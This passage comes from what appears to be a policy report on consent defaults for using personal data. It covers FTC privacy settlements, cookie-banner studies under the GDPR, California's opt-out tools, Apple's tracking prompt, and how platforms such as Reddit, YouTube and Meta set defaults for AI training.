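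Beacon's default was easy to reverse for several reasons. Users found out about it because their friends could see what they had bought, and they could quickly organise a protest on Facebook itself. Facebook alone controlled the setting and could change it for everyone in a day. Its partners risked losing their own customers. Facebook also gave up little, because Beacon was new and not yet an important source of income.

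The sale of posts for AI training would be much harder for users to notice because it puts no message in anyone's feed, and a blogger would probably never learn that their posts were in a data set. Even if a protest won an opt-in rule, the rule would come too late for posts that a partner had already received.

### Gateway Learning and the rule for old data

Beacon applied a new practice to new purchases. Earlier, in 2004, the FTC had brought its first case over applying new terms to data already collected, against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products.

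The FTC had no general privacy law to enforce, so it relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable people about something material, meaning something likely to affect their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

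Gateway's privacy policy had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' details without their explicit consent. According to the FTC, the company began renting them out in April 2003, including the age ranges and gender of customers' children. In June, without telling customers, it rewrote the policy to allow this, and it continued to rent out details collected under the old policy until 1 July. The FTC alleged that the false promises were deceptive and that applying the new policy to data Gateway had already collected was unfair. Howard Beales, the FTC's consumer protection director at the time, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played."

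Gateway settled without admitting it had broken the law and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. Its old policy had also promised customers a chance to opt out if the policy changed. The FTC could have held the company to that promise but instead required it to get opt-in consent.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) based the unfairness charge on unwanted mail and telephone calls. A customer whose details Gateway had rented out could cite these as injuries. Substantial injury would be harder to show for someone whose old blog posts were among billions of documents used to train a model.

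The credit card company Visa saw that the settlement might threaten the opt-out rule for banks and asked the FTC to clarify that it did not. The FTC (2004) agreed that the order did not alter the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. It called the opt-in remedy "appropriate under these circumstances", a much narrower claim than saying that every retroactive change needs opt-in consent.

The FTC applied similar reasoning to Facebook. In December 2009 Facebook had made some information public, such as users' lists of friends, even if they had set it to private. The FTC announced a settlement in November 2011 and made the order final in August 2012. It brought another such case in 2023 against 1Health.io, a genetic testing company that had widened the range of businesses with which it could share customers' data. The three orders require affirmative consent, the FTC's term for opt-in, in different circumstances:

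| Company and year | When the order requires affirmative consent |
|---|---|
| Gateway Learning, 2004 | Before the company shares data collected under the old policy, or applies any later material change to data it already holds |
| Facebook, 2012 | Before the company shares non-public information beyond the limits of a user's privacy settings |
| 1Health.io, 2023 | Before the company shares health data with outside firms, including data from before the policy change |

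An order binds only the company that agreed to it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated its 2012 order. For other companies, the binding law is Section 5, and the orders suggest how the FTC is likely to apply it. All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided in them whether a retroactive change without opt-in consent is unfair. In a 2012 report, the FTC also recommended that all companies get affirmative consent before using data in a materially different way than they had described when they collected it. The FTC did not intend to enforce this recommendation where it went further than existing law.

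If Automattic had been under the same order as Facebook, the Facebook terms would have protected only non-public information, including private answers and posts that users had set to private. Most of the posts that Tumblr compiled were public, so the terms would not have covered them.

### The warning of February 2024

On 13 February 2024 (Crowell & Moring, *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law*, 2024), FTC staff published a blog post about companies that quietly change their terms to use customers' data for AI. They wrote that it "may be unfair or deceptive" for a company to start sharing data with third parties or using it for AI training if it tells people only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. They cited the Gateway and genetic testing cases as precedents. They also noted that a company could attract users with strong privacy promises and then break those promises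 once switching to another service had become difficult.

The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) told clients that retroactive material changes "require affirmative consent". This is prudent advice and a fair summary of the Gateway order, but it goes further than the FTC staff did. The staff condemned changes that companies made without telling people or getting their agreement, and did not address a company that gives prominent notice and lets people opt out.

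Automattic did roughly that two weeks later, so it did not simply amend its terms quietly. A Gateway-style complaint would also need a promise that the company had broken, and most of the posts were already public. The unanswered asks and private answers in Tumblr's 2014–2023 data would make a stronger case if any of them reached an AI company, because Tumblr had treated them as private. The warning also did not specify how many people a notice has to reach.

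VentureBeat thought the warning was late because companies had already been changing their terms. It cited Google, which had updated its privacy policy in July 2023.

### The FTC's position in 2025 and 2026

The FTC has not withdrawn the Gateway principle, but its leaders now interpret Section 5 more narrowly. Gizmodo reported that in March 2025 the agency, under its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, removed more than 300 older posts from its website, many of them critical of technology and AI companies. The removals did not change the law, because the posts had never created legal duties.

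In his September 2025 speech, which gave his own views, Mufarrige rejected "backdoor-legislating through settlement, blog post, or policy statement". The February 2024 warning was a blog post that relied on settlements, so companies have less reason to fear it now. Mufarrige wanted the FTC to use Section 5 only when a company undermines consumers' choice or evidence shows that the harm outweighs the benefits. He also promised to investigate companies whose privacy notices kept people from making a meaningful choice. That could include a company that hides a new AI use in its terms.

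Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, added that privacy is often a secondary feature of a product, so promises about it may be less likely to be material. This reasoning would make it harder to prove deception over a promise that few users considered when they signed up. It is somewhat persuasive for a blogging service, which people choose mainly for its features and community. But users can hardly take into account a use of their posts that nobody had thought of when they joined.

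The FTC still takes action against some companies that break privacy promises. In March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid, which had promised that, outside certain categories, it would share personal information only after telling users and letting them opt out. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had instead given an outside company nearly three million user photos, plus location and other data, without limiting their use. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) identifies the recipient as Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had allegedly invested.

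The settlement bars OkCupid from misrepresenting its data practices. The terms the FTC announced do not require it to get affirmative consent before sharing data, and Law360 reported that they include no payment or order to delete data. That is a milder remedy than Gateway received for a similar broken promise, although Gateway rewrote its policy and applied the new version to old data, while OkCupid allegedly ignored the policy it had.

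The FTC still imposes some opt-in remedies. *FTC Finalizes Order Against GM and OnStar Over Driver Data* describes an order that requires the carmaker and its connected-car service to get affirmative express consent before they collect drivers' data or disclose it to outside firms. The FTC proposed the order in January 2025, before its change of leadership, and finalized it under Ferguson.

Cox Media Group and two other companies sold a marketing service that supposedly listened to conversations through people's devices. The companies told customers that these people had opted in by accepting their apps' terms. In May 2026 the FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone and consisted of resold email lists. It added that clicking through mandatory terms would not have been opt-in consent "for such an invasive service". A Jetpack employee had used an argument similar to the companies'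 in 2024 to defend the collection of posts from self-hosted blogs. But the FTC was writing about voice recordings from inside people's homes, and it may not take the same view of public blog posts.

The FTC seems unlikely to issue a general rule on consent for AI training soon. In January 2026 Mufarrige said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). The FTC proposed a policy statement on AI later that year, but it concerned state laws that require companies to alter their models' output.

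Existing FTC orders may not last their full term. In 2022 Twitter settled a case over its ad targeting, which had used telephone numbers and email addresses that users provided for account security. Its successor, X Corp., asked the FTC on 15 May 2026 to set aside or modify the resulting order. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Budington (2026) argued in *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* that a company should not escape its obligations by changing its name. X complained that the order was holding back its work on AI, but Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) pointed out that the company was already training its Grok model on American users' posts by default while the order was in force.

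## Cookie banners, sale opt-outs and phone tracking prompts, 2018–2026

While the FTC worked case by case, the European Union, California and Apple each changed the rules for part of the tracking market between 2018 and 2021. The European Union required consent before most online tracking, and Apple required iPhone apps to ask before tracking their users. Both changes began on a known date and left some users unaffected, so researchers could compare affected and unaffected users. California still let businesses sell residents' data by default, but it gave residents a right to stop the sales and tried to make objecting easier.

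### Europe's demand for an affirmative act

European law had required consent for non-essential cookies since 2009, but many websites told visitors that they agreed by continuing to browse. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from 25 May 2018, defined consent as a statement or "clear affirmative action". According to its preamble, "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" should not count as consent. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that pre-ticked boxes had not been valid consent under the older law either.

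Under the GDPR, silence does not count as consent, so a company that relies on consent in Europe cannot obtain it by default. The GDPR allows some other grounds for using personal data, but regulators considered consent the appropriate one for advertising cookies. The law left each website to design its own consent request.

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) measured how the design of cookie notices affected visitors' responses. Between November 2018 and March 2019, they showed different notices to 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce website. When a notice with equal "Accept" and "Decline" buttons appeared as a bar at the top of the screen, 2.9 percent of visitors clicked either button, compared with 37.1 percent when it appeared at the bottom left. If the site had treated silence as permission, it would have counted at least 97 percent of visitors shown the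 top bar as consenting, though nearly all of them had given no answer.

Another experiment used a notice with a tick-box for each category of cookie, such as analytics or marketing. Some visitors saw empty boxes and others saw boxes already ticked. Each version went to roughly 4,000 people, so the results can be stated over two populations:

| Boxes at the start | Accepted everything, among those who accepted or declined everything | Accepted everything, among all visitors shown the notice |
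|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.16% (2 of 1,239) | About 0.05% |
| Ticked | 83.55% (1,153 of 1,380) | About 29% |

The gap is 83 percentage points in the first column and 28 in the second, because most visitors never answered. Both gaps are at least as large as the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for defaults in general. The visitors were real customers who did not know they were in an experiment when they chose, so these results are also better evidence about websites than most of the survey-panel studies.

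The 0.16 percent figure understates the share of people willing to accept cookies, about as badly as pre-ticked boxes overstated it. The boxes started empty, so agreeing to everything meant ticking several of them, and anyone who pressed the submit button without touching them declined. When the same site offered plain "Accept" and "Decline" buttons with neither highlighted, more people accepted than declined.

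Even the people who clicked "Accept" had often not made a considered choice. The typical visitor took four to eight seconds to answer. Only 110 people completed a follow-up survey, so its results are rough. Of the 61 who had clicked on a notice, 44 said it was annoying them and 16 thought the site would not work otherwise. Of the 49 who had not clicked, 20 had not seen the notice. Some respondents thought the site would set no cookies unless they answered, the same misunderstanding that one American bank customer had about the 2001 privacy notices.

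Utz and colleagues compared their results with three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies cookie notices to websites. Acceptance was 5.6 percent when the boxes started empty and 98.8 percent when they started ticked. The website owners chose their own designs, so some of that difference could come from the kinds of site that chose each one. The records still show that the pattern was not unique to the German site.

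### How websites built the question

A website that earns money from tracking has little reason to ask for consent neutrally. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined 680 of the most visited websites in the United Kingdom, all using consent software from one of five leading suppliers, in September 2019, sixteen months after the GDPR took effect. They applied three minimum tests drawn from European law: the visitor must agree by a clear act, refusing everything must take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box may start ticked.

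Only 11.8 percent of the sites passed all three. About a third treated something other than agreement as consent, including 16.8 percent that counted the visit itself. Half had no button to refuse everything, and 56.2 percent pre-ticked optional boxes. Sites that named the outside companies receiving data listed a median of 315. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions averaged nearly 8,000 words, about half an hour's reading.

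The same researchers then tested how the design of a consent notice affects acceptance. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that showed them consent notices during their normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page, so that refusing took an extra step, raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

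The sample was small, with forty mostly young and university-educated participants, although each answered many notices. The result is probably a fair guide to the direction of the effect but a weaker one to its size. The effect also differs from the one in the German experiment, because a pre-ticked box changes what happens to people who do not choose, whereas a hidden refusal button discourages people who are trying to choose by making refusal more work. Twenty-five participants later said their answers did not match what they ideally wanted, and they blamed the design of the notices more often than anything else.

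Researchers call such designs dark patterns, meaning interfaces that steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a manual check of 300 news websites that found dark patterns on 297. Regulators penalised some of the worst examples, but they had to pursue companies one at a time, years after the law had supposedly settled the matter. *Cookiescanner* (2023) cites a €150 million fine against Google for a notice that showed its refusal option only after a further click.

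### What advertisers lost when Europeans could refuse

Despite poor compliance, the GDPR reduced tracking. Aridor, Che and Salz (2022), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, used records from a company that placed ads on most of the large online travel agencies. They compared travel sites in five European countries with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia, from six weeks before the law applied to eight weeks after. Any new gap between the two groups can be attributed to the law if they would otherwise have followed the same trend.

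The number of cookies the company could see in Europe fell by about 12.5 percent relative to the other countries, and recorded searches fell by 10.7 percent. The first figure counts cookies rather than people and averages sites that asked for consent with sites that ignored the law, so it is not an opt-out rate. If only half the sites had offered a working choice, the fall on those sites would have been about twice as large. The 12.5 percent fall is still roughly fifty times the 0.23 percent of American ad displays that went to people who had opted out through AdChoices. The two measures are too different for an exact comparison, but greater concern about tracking among Europeans is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

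The people who remained in the data became easier to track. The chance that a cookie seen one week would appear again four weeks later rose by half a percentage point from about 6 percent, a relative increase of 8 percent. Aridor and colleagues think the main reason is that many of those who opted out had previously protected their privacy by deleting or blocking cookies, so they looked like new customers each time they returned. When they opted out, these apparent new customers disappeared from the data.

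A small example shows why advertisers might pay more as a result. Suppose five people click on an ad and three buy a ticket, but one buyer blocks cookies, so the advertiser cannot connect that purchase with the click. The advertiser sees two sales from five clicks, or 40 percent, when the true figure is 60 percent. If that buyer opts out and never sees the ad, the advertiser sees two sales from four clicks, or 50 percent. The ad looks more effective although nobody else has changed their behaviour.

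Clicks on the ads fell by 13.5 percent, and advertisers gradually raised their average bid by about 12 percent. The estimated loss of revenue was large enough to matter to the company, but too imprecise to distinguish from no loss. The company's predictions of who would buy were about as accurate as before.

This is some of the best evidence that an industry can survive when more people are able to refuse. But it comes from one company in a favourable position, because its advertisers bid on the trip a person was searching for and knew less about that person's past than advertisers on a social network would. The travel data also show a disadvantage for people who consent, since those who withdrew made those who stayed more visible. This differs from the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which people who share data expose those who do not.

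### The proposal to end cookie banners

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this choice from the website to the browser. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the proposal would have added two articles to the GDPR. Article 88a set rules for cookies, and Article 88b dealt with consent, refusal and objection by "automated and machine-readable means". A person could have stated a preference once, and websites would have had to obey it. The European consumer federation BEUC (2026) called this one of the few measures in the package that simplified anything for consumers.

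The governments of the member states, meeting as the Council of the EU, removed the browser signal. The campaign group noyb said that Germany, France and Poland had pushed for this and that Google had circulated a paper against the article. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, also attributed the change to intensive lobbying. PPC Land reported that a June draft kept Article 88a, which would let users refuse in one click and make sites wait six months before asking again.

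The Council's position, agreed on 21 October 2026, dropped both articles. Six purposes would need no consent, including measuring ads matched only to the content of a page, and a site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). None of this is law. Parliament must first adopt its own position, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects in February 2027. Nineteen digital rights groups are campaigning to restore the Commission's version, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*.

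### California's right to stop sales

California set the opposite default. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2020, a business may sell someone's personal information until that person objects, but it needs opt-in consent for children under 16. Businesses that sell data must normally provide a link for opting out.

Even people who had decided to opt out and knew which company to approach often had trouble with the opt-out link. In 2020 the consumer organisation Consumer Reports asked 543 Californians to send opt-out requests to 214 data brokers, companies that trade in information about people they have no direct dealings with. Three volunteers tested each broker. For 42.5 percent of the brokers, at least one volunteer could not find the link. In about 46 percent of attempts, the volunteer did not know afterwards whether the request had worked.

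O'Connor and colleagues (2021), in *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous*, studied ordinary websites and tested opt-out designs on 4,357 users. Most sites that offered an opt-out used a link rather than a banner, and many sent people to a form or steered them away from objecting. In the tests, such features reduced opt-outs even among people who said they were uncomfortable with the sale of their data. The law gave people the right to object but did not make objecting easy, and companies that stood to lose from objections designed the forms.

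Large businesses must publish yearly counts of the requests they receive. Each count covers one company, and a person may appear in dozens of them, so adding them up would not produce a statewide opt-out rate. Tools that replace many requests with one give a better indication of how many people will act.

### A browser signal with legal force

The Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is a browser signal like Do Not Track that asks websites not to sell or share the user's data. Unlike Do Not Track, it has legal force in California, where businesses covered by the state's privacy law must treat it as a valid opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state attorney general's allegations that it had ignored such signals and committed other violations.

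Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo built in the opt-out signal, but users of Chrome and Safari, which have most of the market, needed extra software to send it. A California law signed in October 2025 requires browsers to offer a setting for sending such a signal from 1 January 2027, but does not require them to turn it on by default. Californians will be able to refuse thousands of companies with one choice, but those who leave the setting off will still count as willing to have their data sold.

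A browser signal identifies a browser, as the old opt-out cookies did. If the user is logged in, the business can apply the opt-out to their account. Otherwise it may know only that someone using this browser has opted out, which does not help it find that person in a list it bought years ago.

### One deletion request to every data broker

California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to residents in January 2026, deals with that older data. The Markup's *How Californians can use a new state website* (2026) describes how people fill in a few forms to stop brokers from tracking them or selling their information. The state then makes the request available to every registered broker. According to Jackson's *California's Privacy Delete Button* (2026), more than 600 brokers are registered, and they must check for matches every 45 days. If a broker deletes a person's file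 and later buys a new one, it must delete that too.

Before this, people had to contact each company separately. Jackson recalls that reporters found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code that kept the pages out of Google's search results. An innocent purpose seems unlikely in so many cases.

Jackson reports that more than 300,000 Californians signed up in the first five months. This is the only published figure found for this report, and it comes from a lawyer's newsletter that promotes the service. If each request reached 600 brokers, the requests replaced about 180 million separate letters. Still, less than 1 percent of the state's 39 million residents had signed up. By comparison, people added phone numbers equal to about 6 percent of residential lines to the Do Not Call registry in four days.

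Both services offered a free central opt-out backed by law, so the low figure for DROP shows that making it easy to opt out is not always enough to get people to do it. People knew when a telemarketer called and could notice when the calls stopped, whereas few can name a data broker. DROP applicants also have to prove that they live in California. Those who signed up early had to wait for results because brokers did not have to process requests until 1 August 2026.

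That start date also explains the lack of compliance figures. The State of California's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)* page warns that a broker's response can take up to 90 days to appear. In June, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers to help test whether brokers would obey. Until someone carries out such a test, the number of sign-ups doesn't show whether brokers are deleting data.

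DROP would be of limited use to a Tumblr user. A platform is not acting as a broker when it collects posts directly from its users, and California's privacy law largely excludes information that people have made public themselves.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that apps can use to recognise the same phone. Until April 2021, apps could read it unless the owner had turned on a setting that limited this. Apple's App Tracking Transparency then made the identifier unavailable until the owner agreed. To get access, an app must show a prompt for permission to track activity "across other companies' apps and websites". The owner can choose "Ask App Not to Track" or "Allow".

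An app that has not asked for permission gets no identifier, so the system's default protects the user. The prompt also blocks the screen until the person answers, which forces a choice. In practice, European banners often had neither feature. Apple could also enforce part of the result with software, whereas a regulator would have needed a complaint and an investigation.

Early reports of the opt-in rate varied widely. Flurry, an analytics company, put it at about 4 percent of daily users in the United States in the first weeks, when many apps had not yet asked. AppsFlyer, an advertising measurement company, later reported about 46 percent among people who had seen the prompt, which is closer to how people respond when they have to answer. Flurry's figure is closer to the share of users whose data advertisers could use at the time.

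For some purposes even 46 percent is too high. To connect an ad in one app with a purchase in another, an advertiser needed permission in both. If a person's answers in the two apps were unrelated, the share who agreed twice would be

0.46 × 0.46 = 0.21, or 21 percent.

People who agree once are more likely to agree again, so the real share would be somewhere between 21 and 46 percent.

Germany's competition authority found that Apple, which sells advertising itself, had given its own apps more favourable consent prompts than other developers' apps, as Deccan Chronicle's *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026) reported. Tsai (2026), in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, quotes the writer Nick Heer, who pointed out that Apple put the option to refuse at the top of the box for other companies' tracking and at the bottom for its own personalised ads.

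In August 2026 Apple agreed to remove discouraging words and symbols from the prompt and let apps explain why they want permission. It will also apply the same rules to its own services. Belfiore (2026), in *En Europe, Apple va revoir son anti tracker pour iOS*, expected this change to reach almost all of the EU. Rijo (2026), in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*, reports that a full-page version will replace the old box in five countries with iOS 27.2, and that apps will be able to ask again a year after a refusal. If the opt-in rate rises in those countries but not elsewhere, the difference will show how much of the old refusal rate came from Apple's presentation.

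### The cost of the prompt and the tracking that continued

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told investors in early 2022 that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Meta had reason to blame Apple for poor results, but independent research also found large effects. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) compared Meta ads that depended on data about later purchases with ads that did not. The click rate on the first kind fell by about 37 percent relative to the second, and online shops that relied heavily on Meta lost revenue, especially the smaller ones.

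In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, some of whom worked for Meta, ran an experiment that withheld this kind of data from the system that chose who saw an ad. The median cost of winning one extra customer rose from $43.88 to $60.19. These results look much worse than the travel company's because the ads depended on data about what people had done elsewhere, which Apple's prompt cut off.

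Less tracking had benefits too. Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, compared American neighbourhoods with more and fewer iPhone users before and after the change. A 10 percent higher share of iPhone users was associated with about 3 percent fewer complaints of financial fraud. Estimates of a default's cost usually include lost advertising revenue but leave out gains like this, which are harder to see and go to people who do not know they have benefited.

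Refusing did not stop all tracking. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared 1,759 iPhone apps from before the change with their later versions. Apple blocked access to the advertising identifier, but the apps contained about as many tracking components as before, and many still collected details of the phone that companies can combine to recognise it, a method called fingerprinting. A few apps used an outside company's servers to create a substitute identifier, against Apple's rules. When a user chose "Ask App Not to Track", Apple could withhold its own identifier but could only ask the app not to create another.

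### Three remedies and the response to each

A protective default covers people who never hear about the use of their data, provided that the company cannot manufacture their agreement. A forced choice records what people say when asked, including the many who would agree, but their answers depend on who writes the question. A central opt-out helps only people who already object and know that the service exists.

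In each case, companies changed the part of the process they still controlled. European websites could not lawfully treat silence as consent, so they made accepting easier than refusing. Californian businesses had to accept opt-out requests, but they made the forms hard to find or use. App developers lost one identifier for tracking users, and some looked for another.

Repeated asking is the next obvious response, and the EU and Apple are both settling how often companies may do it. Suppose that each time a company repeats its question, one in ten of the people who are still refusing gives in, and that the company asks as often as the rules allow. After three years, the results would be:

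| Minimum wait after a refusal | Further requests in three years | Share of original refusers who have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 9 | 61% |
| Six months | 6 | 47% |
| One year | 3 | 27% |

The one-in-ten figure is invented, and some people do change their minds for good reasons. But if a company may keep asking people who refuse, and doesn't have to ask again once they agree, its opt-in rate will rise over time even if nobody's opinion of tracking has improved.

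The remedies also differ in how they treat data that has already been shared. From April 2021, Apple's prompt withheld the identifier, but it did not recall data that apps had already passed on. Refusing a cookie banner likewise affects only what the site collects afterwards, although European law gives people separate rights to seek deletion. Only DROP sends the objection to downstream recipients and requires them to delete the data they hold. This works because California requires brokers to register, which gives the state a list of companies to contact. Buyers that do not count as brokers under California law are not on that list, so they never receive the request.

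## Platform defaults for AI training, 2022–2026

California's deletion service does not cover platforms, which in most countries have set their own defaults for AI training. A platform that trains its own models on users' posts can leave an objector's posts out of the next model, because it still holds the data. If it licenses the posts to another developer, it depends on that developer to delete its copy. The same company may set different defaults for its own training and for licensing, as Google does with YouTube.

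### DeviantArt and Zoom change course

DeviantArt, a website where artists show their work, reversed its default on AI training in about a day. On 11 November 2022 it launched DreamUp, an image generator based on Stable Diffusion, whose developers had trained it on a large collection of pictures from the web. DeviantArt also introduced a label that told outside AI developers not to train on a picture. At first artists had to apply the label themselves, and DeviantArt treated unlabelled pictures as available for training. After users protested angrily, it labelled every picture automatically unless the artist chose otherwise.

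The reversal resembled Facebook's retreat over Beacon. DeviantArt also gave up little, because it was not selling the pictures, and it kept DreamUp online. The new default covered artists who had died or left the site and so could not have opted out. But it was only a request to outside developers, and it came too late for pictures already used to train Stable Diffusion.

The video-calling company Zoom backed down almost as quickly in August 2023, after customers noticed that its terms, revised that spring, seemed to let it train AI on their calls. Within days, Zoom promised not to use their audio, video or chats for training. Its customers included hospitals, schools and law firms, which could easily switch to another service.

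### Reddit and Stack Overflow license their archives

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, had much more money at stake. In February 2024, shortly before it went public, it announced a licensing deal with Google that Reuters reported was worth about $60 million a year. In its share prospectus, Reddit said it expected at least $66.4 million from data licences in 2024, equal to about 8 percent of its 2023 revenue. It announced a deal with OpenAI in May.

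Reddit gave users no setting to keep their posts out of these deals, so those who objected could only delete what they had written and stop posting. Reddit said it required its partners to respect deletions, a firmer commitment than Automattic's promise to ask its partners to honor users' choices. In March 2024 Reddit disclosed that the FTC had opened an inquiry into its sale and sharing of users' posts for AI training.

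Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a partnership with OpenAI on 6 May 2024. Some contributors tried to delete or overwrite their answers in protest, but moderators restored the posts and suspended some of the accounts.

Stack Overflow had a reasonable defence. Contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence that they cannot withdraw, and it lets anyone reuse an answer if they credit the author. Thousands of programmers may rely on one popular answer, so they have an interest in it too. Contributors had also accepted the licence when they posted, which is better evidence of permission than failing to find a setting years later. But they presumably had other programmers in mind. Many of the answers were more than ten years old, and the people who wrote them could not have expected a company to sell their answers in bulk to the developer of a chatbot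 that might replace the site.

Neither platform changed its default. Both were earning money from posts that users had already written, and those posts stayed on the platform when a user left in protest.

### YouTube's two rules

In December 2024 YouTube added a setting, off by default, that let creators allow outside companies to train AI on their videos. Creators could allow all outside companies or choose from a list that included OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The default therefore excluded videos on abandoned channels, whereas Automattic's default included abandoned blogs.

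Google, YouTube's parent company, did not apply this rule to itself. It confirmed to CNBC in June 2025 that it used YouTube videos to train its own models, including the video generator Veo 3. Ordinary video makers cannot refuse that use while keeping their videos on the site.

Both defaults suit Google, which benefits from its own training and has no obvious reason to give rivals video for free. An opt-in rule can protect a platform's data from competitors as well as its users. It still protects people who do nothing, and it shows that a very large platform can run an opt-in setting. YouTube attached no payment to the setting at launch, so most video makers had little reason to turn it on.

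### Meta's second attempt in Europe

Meta wanted to train on posts from countries where the law does not accept silence as consent, so it relied on "legitimate interests" instead. Under this GDPR provision, a company can use personal data without asking first if it needs the data for a proper purpose and people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. People can still object. In *Meta plans to use Facebook and Instagram data to train artificial intelligence* (2025), the Icelandic Data Protection Authority told readers, "If you do nothing, Meta will assume that you have agreed". This described the practical effect accurately, though it was loose as a statement of law.

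Meta presented its first plan to train AI on European users' data in March 2024 and paused it that June after Ireland's data protection regulator, the DPC, raised concerns (DPC, 2025). The plan covered public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. *Meta pauses plans to train AI using European users’ data* (2024) reported that users had to click about six times to reach the objection form, which required them to justify their objection. It suggested that Meta had avoided asking users to opt in because too few would do so. Stefano Fratta, a privacy director at Meta, called the pause "a step backwards for European innovation".

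Training began on 27 May 2025, nearly a year later. By then, the DPC reported, Meta had notified all users in both years, given them more time, made the form easier to use, and added measures to remove identifying details from the training data. Kobie noted in *Meta just revived plans to train AI models with European user data* that Meta promised to honour the objections it had received in 2024. The consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg described the new procedure as entering an email address and pressing send. Regulators had made it much easier to opt out, but Meta still included everyone who did not object.

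Meta's default covered all public information people had shared "since you created your account", according to a Meta notice quoted in a court judgment translated by PPC Land (2025). In *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, Malta's regulator, the IDPC, thought that using social posts as training data might not be compatible with the purpose for which Meta had collected them. Under the GDPR, that incompatibility would be a problem even if Meta had a legitimate interest.

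Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg warned that only people who objected by 26 May 2025 could keep their data out of training completely, because a later objection does not undo training that has already happened. An objection also does not cover photographs of a person on someone else's account, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) by Datenschutz Hamburg, the city's regulator. The regulator added that Meta would also use the posts outside its own networks, to train its Llama language models. Meta had released earlier Llama models for anyone to download, so others could end up with a model trained on the posts, even though Meta was not giving the posts themselves to other companies.

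### The Cologne ruling

A consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tried to stop Meta's AI training before it started. The heise online article *Urgent decision* reports that the Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected the association's request in summary proceedings on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta's start date. The court found no breach of the GDPR or of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that, among other things, restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data.

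The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate purpose and needed a very large amount of data for it. They did not think Meta could achieve as much by less intrusive means. They also took into account that search engines could already find the public posts, and that users could object or make their posts private.

This is the best judicial support so far for an opt-out rule in AI training. The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the decision convincing, and Taylor Wessing (2025) said its reasoning mattered to any company that wanted to train AI on customers' data. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision* makes clear that the ruling rested on a preliminary review. The judges also found that Meta did not need users' agreement, and did not treat users' inaction as agreement. A company can cite the ruling to say that its training was probably lawful, but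 not that its users consented.

### What German users knew and wanted

Whether a company can rely on legitimate interest depends partly on what users reasonably expect, so the campaign group noyb (2025) commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Of those surveyed, 73 percent had heard of Meta's plans from some source, and 7 percent wanted Meta to train AI on their data. Only 39 percent of Facebook users remembered Meta's email, and 40 percent of Instagram users remembered the notice in the app. Among those over 60, 48 percent remembered hearing from Meta, compared with 21 percent of those aged 16 to 30.

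noyb was threatening to sue Meta at the time, and it presented the survey as favourably to its own side as it could. "Want" is a demanding word. Plenty of people may not mind AI training without wanting it, so the remaining 93 percent cannot all be counted as objectors. People also forget notices they have read. noyb estimated that 68.5 million Europeans had never heard of the plans, but that is 25 percent of Meta's 274 million users in the EU, when the survey found 27 percent. It also assumes that awareness in the rest of Europe matched Germany's.

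Even so, the 27 percent who had not heard of the plans could hardly have objected to them. If everyone else had objected, Meta could still have used the posts of nearly four times as many people as wanted it to. Some of the 27 percent may have had no public posts, but probably too few to close the gap. They were unaware of the plans despite an unusually well-publicised dispute, with two rounds of notices and warnings from regulators and consumer groups. A smaller platform would have trouble making even as large a share of its users aware.

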